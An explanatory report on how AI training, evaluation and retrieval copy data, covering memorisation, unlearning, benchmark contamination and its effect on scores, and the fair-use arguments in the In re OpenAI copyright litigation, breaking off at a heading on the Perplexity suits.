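# Obligations for AI training, evaluation and retrieval uses of data

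## Three uses of the same data and three kinds of obligation

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can use the same data for training, evaluation or retrieval. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of text or other material. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In evaluation, someone measures the model by running it on data, without changing the weights. Retrieval happens at inference time, the period in which a finished model answers requests. The system fetches documents while answering a request and adds them to the model's input so that the answer can draw on them.

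In December 2026, courts, legislators and standards bodies were still deciding which of these uses need permission or payment, and whether the rules should differ by use. Much depends on what each use copies and where the copy ends up. Two examples illustrate this. One is a New York Times investigation of taxi medallions, the permits that let a yellow cab operate in New York. The other is an abstract algebra question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects that developers have long used to compare language models. Models have reproduced both long passages of the article and questions from the exam without being given that text in the input.

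### Training

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the copying step by step. A developer downloads the article, moves it between storage systems, converts its format and keeps it in a filtered dataset. Before training, the developer copies that dataset again to fast storage. The training software then loads the text in batches, compares the model's predictions with the actual words and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The temporary copies disappear, but major developers often keep their datasets for later models, and the weights may retain some of the article.

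Lawyers call this memorisation, and *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives a definition that a court could use. A model has memorised a specific piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. The paper's example is the taxi story. The Times's complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, showed GPT-4 continuing the story almost word for word for several paragraphs. GPT-4 left out the word "signature" from "signature yellow cabs" and skipped a paragraph about the $855 million that the city had made from medallions.

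OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. But a short prompt does not contain the hundreds of words that follow it, so those words must come from the model's weights, as Cooper and Grimmelmann and the U.S. Copyright Office conclude. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could sue a toothpick company on the newspaper's grounds, since a suitably chosen measurement of a toothpick encodes any article. The comparison fails because the person measuring the toothpick supplies the article by choosing the measurement.

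How much text the weights hold is less settled. The Office cites a measurement in which GPT-J 6B, a small open model, had memorised at least 1% of a training set of more than 200 million documents. At that rate, most articles would leave no recoverable text, but 1% of such a set is still a lot of text. Some higher figures look doubtful. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects to a paper that reported models reproducing up to 85–90% of certain books, because it counted matches of only five consecutive words. The usual minimum is 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 37 words. Cooper accepts that memorisation is real, and points to earlier work that extracted a near-verbatim copy of a whole Harry Potter novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

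The evidence for the exam question is more direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which have had no training after pretraining, some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the first algebra question in MMLU, then wrote out the next three in order, with their options and correct answers.

Most developers keep their training files private, though a few publish them, as the research institute AI2 does for its OLMo model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights on cloud servers, so the public can extract memorised text only through prompts, and filters may block it. Meta publishes weights for download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The U.S. Copyright Office, citing the model-hosting site Hugging Face, reports more than six million downloads of one Llama 3 version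 in a month.

Withdrawal is hard even where the developer holds the only copy. Deleting the article from the dataset helps with the next model but does not change the current one. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) explains that a model stores knowledge implicitly in its weights, which makes updates expensive and sources difficult to trace. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact "unlearning" as producing a model statistically identical to one retrained from scratch without the withdrawn data, and calls this "rarely attainable" at large scale. Cheaper methods make a model refuse a question or make a passage less likely to come out. But a paraphrase, a query in another language or a little further training often brings the material back, which makes any legal right to erasure hard to satisfy.

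### Evaluation

The exam question was written for evaluation, which involves modest copying. A test author stores questions and answers in a file. An evaluator feeds each question to the model, records the reply and scores it. The test file, a log of the run and a published score remain afterwards, and the model's weights are unchanged.

The author of a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, decides whether outsiders can see the questions. Benchmarks are often posted on public sites such as GitHub, where anyone can read them and crawlers can collect them as training data. To prevent this, an author can keep some questions private as held-out data. But an evaluator who tests a model that runs on another company's servers sends even the private questions to that company, which may store them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman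 and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of three routes by which test data gets into training, along with the scraping of published test files and the reuse of public source material.

A test's author could also use the taxi story, placing a passage from it above comprehension questions, much as the SQuAD benchmark does with Wikipedia. The author can quickly delete the passage from the test, but copies that other people have downloaded will remain, as will any logs held by companies whose models were tested.

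### Retrieval

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave this technique its name, which engineers usually shorten to RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together, and they stored the vectors in an index. A second network turned the user's question into the same kind of vector. The system then found the passages whose vectors best matched the question's, typically five or ten, and joined them to the question as input for a text-generating model.

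They also tested changing the index while keeping the weights fixed, using one index built from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018. They asked about 82 positions, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holder had changed between those dates. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. So for facts of this kind, removing a document from the index mostly removes its effect on the answers, except for anything the model also holds in its weights.

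Commercial systems retrieve in two ways, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Some developers copy articles into their own database in advance. Others send a query to a search engine when the user asks a question and pull in the full text of the top results. If a user asks who sold taxi medallions to balance New York's budget, the Times story may have been in the developer's database for months, or it may be in a single prompt for a few seconds. The copy in the prompt can also be kept longer, because many chat systems store the conversation history, including the retrieved text. The user normally sees the answer and perhaps a link, but not the retrieved text unless the product displays it.

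OpenAI lets website owners withdraw from training and search separately through robots.txt, the file in which a site states which automated visitors it accepts. Blocking GPTBot signals that OpenAI should not train on the site's content, while blocking OAI-SearchBot removes the site from ChatGPT's search answers, apart from navigational links, after about 24 hours. The settings are independent, but if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so two separate permissions can apply to the same downloaded file. Robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a user's request sends ChatGPT to a page, and OpenAI's guidance lists no crawler for evaluation.

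Retrieval does not harm the exam question in ordinary use, but during a test it can invalidate the result, because a model with web access may find the answer key.

### Consent, licensing and contamination control

Consent concerns whether the person the data describes or the data's owner may refuse a use. These are often different parties. A newspaper owns its article, while a patient seldom owns the copyright in a medical record but has an interest in where it goes. A refusal is also effective only to the extent that someone can carry it out. If a publisher leaves a search index, its pages disappear within a day or so, but a publisher that objects after training has to wait for the next model.

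Licensing sets the terms and the price. An owner can permit one use and refuse another, or set different terms for each, for example by allowing search in return for a link while charging for training. Terms can also cover storage, deletion and what the user may see.

Three legal rules determine how far an owner or a person can insist on either. In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original, and the copier has to prove that the use was fair. The market effect includes substitution, where an output serves the reader in place of the original. Cooper warns against inferring substitution from technical findings, because a model may store a text and even reproduce part of it without replacing the original for anyone.

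The European Union's text and data mining exception permits copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. Purpose limitation is a rule of data-protection law that applies to personal data regardless of who owns the text. An organisation that collected personal data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for an incompatible one, so a hospital that recorded a diagnosis to treat a patient cannot assume that it may also train a model on that record.

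Contamination control is a different sort of duty because it protects people who rely on a test score, who may have no connection with the data's owner. Contamination happens when test material or its answers reach the model before or during the test and distort the score, and the question is who must prevent that. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and one with the answer key, so that someone who sees only the marks can't tell which student reasoned.

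Several parties could carry this duty. Researchers once fixed the training and test sets together, as Zhang and colleagues recall. Now developers choose the training data, usually without releasing it, and outsiders write the tests. Developers can filter test material out of their training data. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models*, report that OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for runs of up to 13 words that also occurred in its benchmarks, and removed them. Such a filter misses rephrased questions. Test authors can help by planting canary strings, unique markers that make their files easy to filter out. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) also recommends that they hold some questions back, build contamination checks into the benchmark, and check whether its source material already appears in common training data.

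That last check matters even when the test questions are secret. An examiner may write new questions from the taxi story and show them to nobody, but if the article is in the training data, the model may still know the answers. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination, one of four kinds that secrecy doesn't prevent. A model can also have learned how an event turned out before the test asks for a prediction, or have practised on so many questions of the same pattern that it needs no reasoning. Finally, it can find the answers during the test, which only the evaluator can check.

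| Use | Consent | Licensing | Contamination control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | May an owner or a person refuse, and does a refusal reach weights that already exist? | What is a fair price for copying once, when the effect lasts as long as the model? | Must the developer search its training data for test questions and publish what it finds? |
| Evaluation | Does measuring a model on a text need permission if the weights stay the same? | May a test's owner allow testing and forbid training on the same file? | Must a company that receives test questions keep them out of its next model? |
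| Retrieval | May a publisher block search, and does the block hold when a user asks for the page? | Should payment follow each answer, and does it matter if readers skip the original? | Who must keep the answers out of reach during a test? |

### What a leak does to a score

If a model that can solve 60% of a 100-question test has memorised the answers to 20 of the questions, it gets those 20 right and about 0.6 × 80 = 48 of the other 80. Its score is about 20 + 48 = 68, eight points too high. The gain is less than 20 because the model would have solved about 12 of the memorised questions anyway.

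More generally, if the model's true success rate is *p* and it has memorised a share *m* of the test, it scores *m* + *p*(1 − *m*), which exceeds *p* by *m*(1 − *p*). Weaker models gain more from the same leak, which adds 14 points instead of eight when the true rate is 30%. A leak can also reverse a ranking, since the model in the example would rank above an uncontaminated model that scored 65.

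Marking every leaked question wrong overcorrects for this, giving 48% in the example, which is 12 points too low. Scoring only the 80 clean questions gives 48/80, the true 60%, provided that the list of leaked questions is complete and that the leaked questions were no easier or harder than the rest.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used the harsher method. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are best read as lower bounds. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 96.3% of the items had leaked and ERNIE's score dropped from 100 to 3.66, so the adjusted score is almost no evidence of whether the model could have written the programs unaided.

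A deliberate leak gives a cleaner measurement because the experimenters know what they added to the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, further trained on different data. With 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks. With 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each benchmark, it averaged 53.27%, a gain of 10.8 points, though it gained nothing on one of the six. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.18%, so adding the benchmarks produced more than half of that improvement with about a hundredth of the data.

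Outsiders can seldom repeat this arithmetic for a commercial model, because they don't know *m*. Zhang and colleagues checked the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024, and found that nine came with open training data or a usable account of the overlap. For the other 21, someone who saw a score of 68 could not reliably work back to the 60.

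## In re OpenAI: training and retrieval before a US court

The New York Times's suit over articles such as the taxi story is now part of a larger case. In April 2025 a federal panel sent a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Some of the plaintiffs are book authors, and the others are news publishers: the Times; the publishers of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and six other newspapers; Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag; the Center for Investigative Reporting; and The Intercept. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, is also a defendant.

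On 4 September 2026 the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a claim without a trial where the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter. Both sides in the authors' case had finished their written arguments on similar motions by late November, and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Judge Stein had not ruled on any of these motions by early December.

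### Two sets of copies

The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million articles. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, their experts contend that about 6.3 million of these were used for training. OpenAI made those copies in bulk, before the models trained on them had responded to any users. It used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of billions of web pages, and built further datasets from other websites.

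OpenAI makes the retrieval copies as ChatGPT answers individual questions. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes a feature called Browse, which the company added in early 2023 because ChatGPT had no information about events after its training data ended. Microsoft's Bing search engine returns links and short snippets, and ChatGPT requests the pages that look relevant, takes an excerpt from each and writes an answer with links. The memorandum's example is a September 2024 exchange about when Hurricane Helene would reach land.

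OpenAI could copy the taxi story once for training and again, years later, to answer a question about medallions. The copyright owner controls each act of copying, so each one needs permission or its own defence. The answer can also infringe if it repeats enough of the story's wording, however the system produced it.

In April 2025 Judge Stein rejected the claim that a model infringes an article by summarising its facts, because nobody owns facts. In October 2025 he let the authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs go ahead, relying on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports. Unlike a summary of a news report, which may carry over only facts, an outline of a novel carries over invented characters and events. Even if an answer is lawful, OpenAI may not have been allowed to copy the page to write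 it, and the dispute over retrieval is mostly about that earlier copy.

OpenAI wants a ruling in its favour on both the training and retrieval claims. The publishers want a ruling on retrieval, which they call grounding, against Microsoft only. They say the issue is not ripe against OpenAI until the judge rules on a pending request for sanctions. Judge Stein could therefore decide the training claim and leave part of the retrieval claim for later.

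### The "use by use" argument

The legal case for treating the two claims separately comes from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court wrote that "the same copying may be fair when used for one purpose but not another." Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince, and in 1984 she licensed the picture to Vanity Fair as a reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made that illustration and a series of other portraits from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation sold a magazine the right to print one of the other portraits. The Court held that this sale had much the same purpose as Goldsmith's own licensing, since both supplied a picture of Prince for a magazine story. It expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had acted fairly in making the portraits.

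On 1 September 2026 the government applied this to AI in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The government is not a party to the case, but a federal statute lets it put its views to any US court. The statement gives two earlier examples of judges separating uses. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes to watch at home, but suggested that reselling the recordings might be different. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered Google's scanning of millions of books. It examined in turn Google's search function, the snippets Google displayed and the copies it gave to libraries, and approved all three.

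The department concludes from this that a judge must assess training without regard to what users later get out of the model. It argues that training reveals nothing to the public and so cannot replace anyone's article, and that owners can sue over any answers that reproduce protected text.

Matthew Sag, a law professor who broadly supports the government's position, thinks that argument goes too far because it would protect training even if a model's answers were plainly unlawful. He agrees that training and output are separate uses that need separate analysis. But he gives the example of a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably writes new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He argues that it would be artificial to say we can learn nothing from those stories about the copying that made them possible. He thinks a judge assessing a developer's training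 should consider how the developer handles outputs, but that a few passages extracted under abnormal conditions prove little.

The fourth fair use factor concerns the effect on the market. Nobody reads a training copy, so it can affect a market only through the model it helps to build. If judges had to ignore everything the model does, this factor would favour the developer in every training case. The U.S. Copyright Office took the opposite approach in its May 2025 report, reasoning that training is rarely anyone's final purpose and that judges should also consider the use as a whole.

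The government's argument supports retrieval much less than it supports training. The department limits its statement to training and concedes that an output may not be transformative if it reconstructs and distributes an original work. It also observes that publishers can sell developers access to real-time and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use, and that some already do. If judges must examine each use separately, OpenAI cannot defend retrieval by arguing that training is fair use.

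### Purpose

Under the first factor, judges call a use transformative when it has a new purpose or character instead of standing in for the original.

On training, OpenAI relies on two rulings from San Francisco in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over the use of their books to train Claude models, Judge William Alsup called the training transformative, "spectacularly so". Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's training of its Llama models on books was highly transformative. OpenAI says the same reasoning applies to news, because the publishers wrote their articles for people to read and OpenAI used them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world.

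Judge Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies and keeping them as a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle that case for $1.5 billion. The publishers in New York similarly treat acquisition as a separate stage of copying.

The publishers answered OpenAI on 23 October. According to *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, they argue that training and retrieval both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. They add that the copying was unjustified because the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise.

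The second point depends on the first. In *Warhol* the Court gave justification the most weight where the copy and the original served the same purpose, so a judge who thinks that training has a new purpose may not care much whether OpenAI could have done without news. OpenAI can also use the admission in its own defense, since it fits the company's account that it gathered text of every kind and did not target journalism. The claim of a shared purpose looks strained for training, because most of what a general model does, from writing code to translating letters, has nothing to do with delivering news.

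The argument that OpenAI's product substitutes for the Times looks stronger for retrieval. Someone who asks when a hurricane will arrive wants the same information as a reader of the Times's weather report, and gets it at the same time. OpenAI calls Browse a research tool that finds pages, extracts facts and writes an original response. Its best precedents are cases about intermediate copying. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's program code to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console. The court held that this was fair use because Accolade needed the copy to reach parts of the code that copyright did not protect, even though its new games competed with Sega's. OpenAI argues that Browse likewise copies an article to reach the facts, which anyone may use.

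The Copyright Office's 2025 report is less favourable to OpenAI on retrieval. It considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when the system summarises or abridges the retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it supplies links. OpenAI's Browse does both, so the dispute is over whether users mainly rely on the answer or follow the link.

*Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked on 29 October to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia argues that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. It also argues that scraping a page should not count as a "use", which contradicts the publishers' claim over acquisition. On 6 November, Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs, and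 Hendrix lists Wikimedia among the organisations that filed.

Wikimedia gives its text away, but its licence requires anyone who reuses an article to credit it and share the result under the same terms. Those conditions do not bind someone whose copying is fair use, because that person does not need a licence. If retrieval is fair use, ChatGPT may answer from Wikipedia without credit. Wikimedia therefore has its own reason to distinguish retrieval from training, although it also accepts the loss of any such claim over training.

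### The nature of the articles and the amount copied

The second factor protects imaginative works more than factual ones, and it applies in the same way to training and retrieval. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both counted it against the developers because the books in their cases were expressive. OpenAI has a stronger position on news, and it has chosen highly factual examples, including sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. An investigation such as the taxi story is harder to describe as purely factual, since the reporter chose what to include and how to tell it. The government expects neither this factor nor the third to matter much.

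On the third factor, OpenAI copied whole articles for training, but the Second Circuit held in the Google case that the amount the public can see matters more than the amount copied. This makes the rate at which ChatGPT repeats articles important to the defence. OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words, so only the longer one passes the usual minimum length for showing memorisation.

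These figures are good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old articles. They are weaker evidence about what the models contain, because the 20 million conversations include unrelated requests, such as those for recipes and computer code. The rate per conversation would be tiny even if the model repeated an article nearly every time someone asked for one. A better measure of the risk would divide by the number of conversations in which users asked about the articles, but OpenAI does not give that number in its account of the sample.

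Experiments that target the articles directly provide some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's expert prompted the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 answers. When he tried to extract the text of 19 articles, using more than 9,400 prompts, he recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts and had access to non-public models. By OpenAI's account, they recovered partial text from fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those articles. OpenAI compares this with the 16% of a book that the authors' experts recovered from Google's snippets in a case that Google won.

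The Times alone asserts rights in just over six million articles, so even 2.6% would be about 157,000. But a short fragment of each would hardly replace the Times for a reader, and OpenAI's numbers appear to give it a strong case on this factor for training.

For retrieval, OpenAI relies on its product's design rather than rarity. It says Browse takes a limited excerpt, does not show that excerpt to the user, and caps the number of words an answer can take from any one source. It adds that for over 96% of the retrieval copies the publishers complain of, it received only a snippet from Bing and never requested the page. Those copies resemble ordinary search, which courts have long tolerated. In the remaining copies, fewer than 4%, ChatGPT went to the publisher's site. These are a much better test of whether retrieval replaces a reader's visit to the site.

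### The market

Both sides put most weight on the fourth factor. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users' visits to the news sites and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on them. The company also points to the Times's growth, including its more than 12 million subscribers, and argues that most of the articles are too old to compete with anything. More than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981.

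The argument from age suits the training claim but is weak for retrieval, because OpenAI built Browse to supply information its models could not contain, much of it current news. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing the two, since web browsing is what lets ChatGPT discuss current events. That is a fair criticism of their training case, but in making it OpenAI comes close to admitting that the competition they fear comes from retrieval.

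The publishers reply that OpenAI and Microsoft must prove the absence of harm. Their best evidence concerns Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot that uses Bing. Microsoft's records show that people clicked through to the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing results, although the figures are hidden in the court file. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers also quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" and contrasted this with a list of links.

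They cite the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, who said that by June 2025 OpenAI took 1,500 pages from sites for each visitor it sent back, whereas Google had taken two in 2015. The ratio shows how little a publisher gets in return for being crawled, but it is poor evidence of lost readers, because it rises when a company crawls more, even if nobody stops visiting.

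OpenAI argues that the lost visits would not count anyway. In the Google case, the Second Circuit imagined a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds it in a snippet. The book's author may lose a sale, but only because the snippet supplied a historical fact, and copyright does not protect facts. OpenAI says the same reasoning applies to an answer in the model's own words.

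This is the best argument for retrieval as fair use, but part of the same judgment helps the publishers. The court noted that Google had turned off snippets for dictionaries, cookbooks and other works in which one snippet would be likely to satisfy the reader's need. The same is true of many news reports. The Second Circuit has also rejected a fair use defense for a service closer to Browse than Google's is. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), a company recorded television broadcasts, made them searchable and let paying clients watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox did not challenge the search function. The court held that the clips were somewhat transformative but not fair use, because they took revenue that Fox could have earned from licensing them. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT writes its own answer instead of replaying the original, but *TVEyes* binds Judge Stein, unlike the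 California rulings.

Licensing raises a problem for both training and retrieval. If a judge counts the fee OpenAI did not pay as harm to the market, then every copier causes harm by not paying, and fair use disappears. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licensing fees for training. The Second Circuit limits the problem by counting only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Publishers can now argue that such a market exists. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists more than 20 publications as partners by 2024, and the Times licenses its work to one AI company while suing three others. Sag thinks developers will buy access to a few concentrated, valuable sources, but that licensing cannot scale to the trillions of words a leading model needs. Current news is the kind of source they would buy.

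### Market dilution

Market dilution is a broader theory of harm that does not require a model to repeat anyone's words. As Judge Chhabria described it in *Kadrey*, people use a model trained on books to produce enormous numbers of new books, which compete with the originals for readers. None of the new books infringes, but together they reduce what human authors can earn and so weaken the incentive to write. He concluded that developers would often need to pay copyright holders for training for this reason, but he ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had barely raised the point and had offered no evidence of it. He also suggested that news might be more exposed to this harm than some other kinds of writing, and the New York publishers quote that suggestion.

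They have tried to supply the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. They calculate from OpenAI's published prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, or less than one cent each. They also describe Prism News, where four employees run 200 AI-generated publications that pose as local newsrooms and hobby sites.

The US Copyright Office endorsed a version of the dilution theory in 2025, while acknowledging that it was new ground. Judge Alsup rejected the theory, comparing the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. The US Department of Justice similarly argues that Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, would have owed him money whenever she published if the theory were right. It argues that copyright protects an author's expression but does not protect against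 competition from other works in the same genre. Sag agrees, and notes that Judge Chhabria's discussion was not necessary to his decision, so it is not binding even in California.

Didion is a weak comparison in one respect, because she could not write a million articles for $6,800. Judge Chhabria's argument rests on that difference in scale. But scale alone does not turn lawful competition into infringement, and he acknowledged that no court before *Kadrey* had relied on dilution to decide a fair use case. The theory also depends on treating training and output as parts of one use. If Judge Stein adopts the government's argument from *Warhol*, dilution can no longer be used to challenge training.

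It would matter less for retrieval, where publishers can point to a particular article that ChatGPT fetched, the answer it wrote and the reader who asked. They don't need to show that a flood of unrelated writing lowered the value of news in general.

### Permission

OpenAI's second defence applies only to retrieval. OpenAI argues that even if Browse's copying was not fair use, the publishers consented to it by not objecting.

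In March 2023 OpenAI announced that Browse would visit websites as ChatGPT-User and explained how to refuse it in robots.txt. Employees of the Times discussed the announcement nine days later. The newspaper took nearly a year to add a refusal, and blocked ChatGPT-User at its servers in April 2024. OpenAI argues that it was entitled to take the newspaper's silence as permission, because two lines of text would have been enough to refuse. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court in Nevada accepted a similar argument from Google about the stored copies of pages offered in its search results.

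The publishers say that copyright owners do not have to opt out, or do anything else, to keep their rights. They add that they objected anyway, through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing. A court in Judge Stein's district rejected an argument based on robots.txt in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), where a company that monitored news for clients had copied extracts from articles. OpenAI answers that the court assumed the file could only admit or refuse all crawlers alike, because Meltwater offered no expert evidence on how robots.txt works. It says that its own crawlers each have a separate name.

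Even if OpenAI is right, the permission has narrow limits. It cannot easily extend beyond 27 December 2023, when the Times sued, because a company can't reasonably believe that an owner suing over its copying agrees to it. The permission also depends on an opt-out that works, and OpenAI's present caveat about pages that users request makes the argument harder to repeat for later copies. The announcement of ChatGPT-User gave no one a chance to refuse training that had already happened. For its training data, OpenAI instead says that Common Crawl followed its own robots.txt policy, that OpenAI used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains and that it did not bypass paywalls.

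Judge Stein has ruled on robots.txt once, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025. Ziff Davis claimed that ignoring the file amounted to breaking a digital lock, and according to Sookman, he held that it did not. That ruling does not help OpenAI much here, because it does not follow that a site without a robots.txt file is open to every crawler.

Some of the publishers' evidence concerns data that owners had shared for a particular use. OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, through the Linguistic Data Consortium. Its licence allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. OpenAI says it did not use the collection to fine-tune GPT-3, meaning to train it further after pretraining. *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (PayAuthors,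 2026) reports that the publishers also allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the Bing index. Publishers let Bing index their pages so that people can find them, and if the allegation is true, the copies went to a company that intended to use them for something else. In both instances, the parties dispute whether the limits on use still applied once OpenAI had the data.

### What the Ross ruling changes

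The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 29 September 2026, four weeks after the government filed its statement. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross wanted to build a rival search tool, but Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Ross then bought thousands of legal questions and answers from a contractor whose lawyers had drawn on the headnotes, and trained its tool on this material. The Third Circuit held that this was not fair use.

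Ross's product was a search tool, not generative AI. It took a lawyer's question and returned passages from judgments, which are public documents, without showing any headnotes. Under the government's use-by-use analysis, Ross should have won easily, because the only copying at issue happened in training and the public saw none of it, but it lost in the Third Circuit. Judge Stein doesn't have to follow that court, but its ruling makes it hard to argue that training is fair merely because it is training.

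The trial judges' findings on each factor show where the three training cases diverged. The *Ross* findings come from Judge Stephanos Bibas's February 2025 decision, before the appeal, in which he ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of the headnotes he considered.

| Case | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* | Owner | Copier | Copier | Owner |
| *Bartz* (training copies) | Copier | Owner | Copier | Copier |
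| *Kadrey* | Copier | Owner | Copier | Copier, for lack of contrary evidence |

All three cases concerned training, so the difference between training and retrieval cannot explain why Ross lost while Anthropic and Meta won. The outcomes can be explained by the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, two factors that favored the same side in each judge's ruling. Ross copied Westlaw's material to sell lawyers a substitute for Westlaw, so the copying had the same purpose as the original and took the same customers. Anthropic and Meta copied novels and other books to build general assistants, and nobody proved that readers were buying fewer of the originals.

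*Ross* suggests that a developer's market matters more than the stage at which it copies, but doesn't prove it, because the case differs from the other two in several ways. Ross trained on material derived largely from a single competitor's work, while Anthropic and Meta used enormous mixed collections. This is a milder form of Sag's Harry Potter example, and a judge could decide *Ross* on that ground without mentioning rivalry. Ross had also asked for a licence and failed to get one. And its tool did not produce new writing, the ability that impressed the California judges in Claude and Llama.

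Judge Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, which the two California judges refused to do. If that is the reason the cases differ, the judges disagreed about the law, and the facts about Ross's business explain less of the difference than they seem to.

A case could separate these explanations if it involved a general model, trained on a vast mixture of text, that competes with one of its sources in that source's own market. *In re OpenAI* comes close. OpenAI told Judge Stein in October that *Ross* is distinguishable, and it has good arguments for this on training. The publishers' articles were part of a very large body of training data, most of them are decades old, and ChatGPT is not a newspaper. If market purpose was what mattered in *Ross*, those facts favour OpenAI.

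OpenAI's position is weaker on retrieval than on training. When ChatGPT fetches a news report published this morning to answer a question about this morning's events, it copies a particular article to meet the same need at the same time. That is closer to Ross's position than anything OpenAI did in pretraining. The stage also affects what an owner can prove. A publisher trying to show that training reduced its readership has to trace the effect through weights trained on millions of documents. With retrieval, the company's own logs can show which page it fetched, what it told the user and whether the user clicked on the link.

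## The Perplexity suits: who copies a page when a user asks

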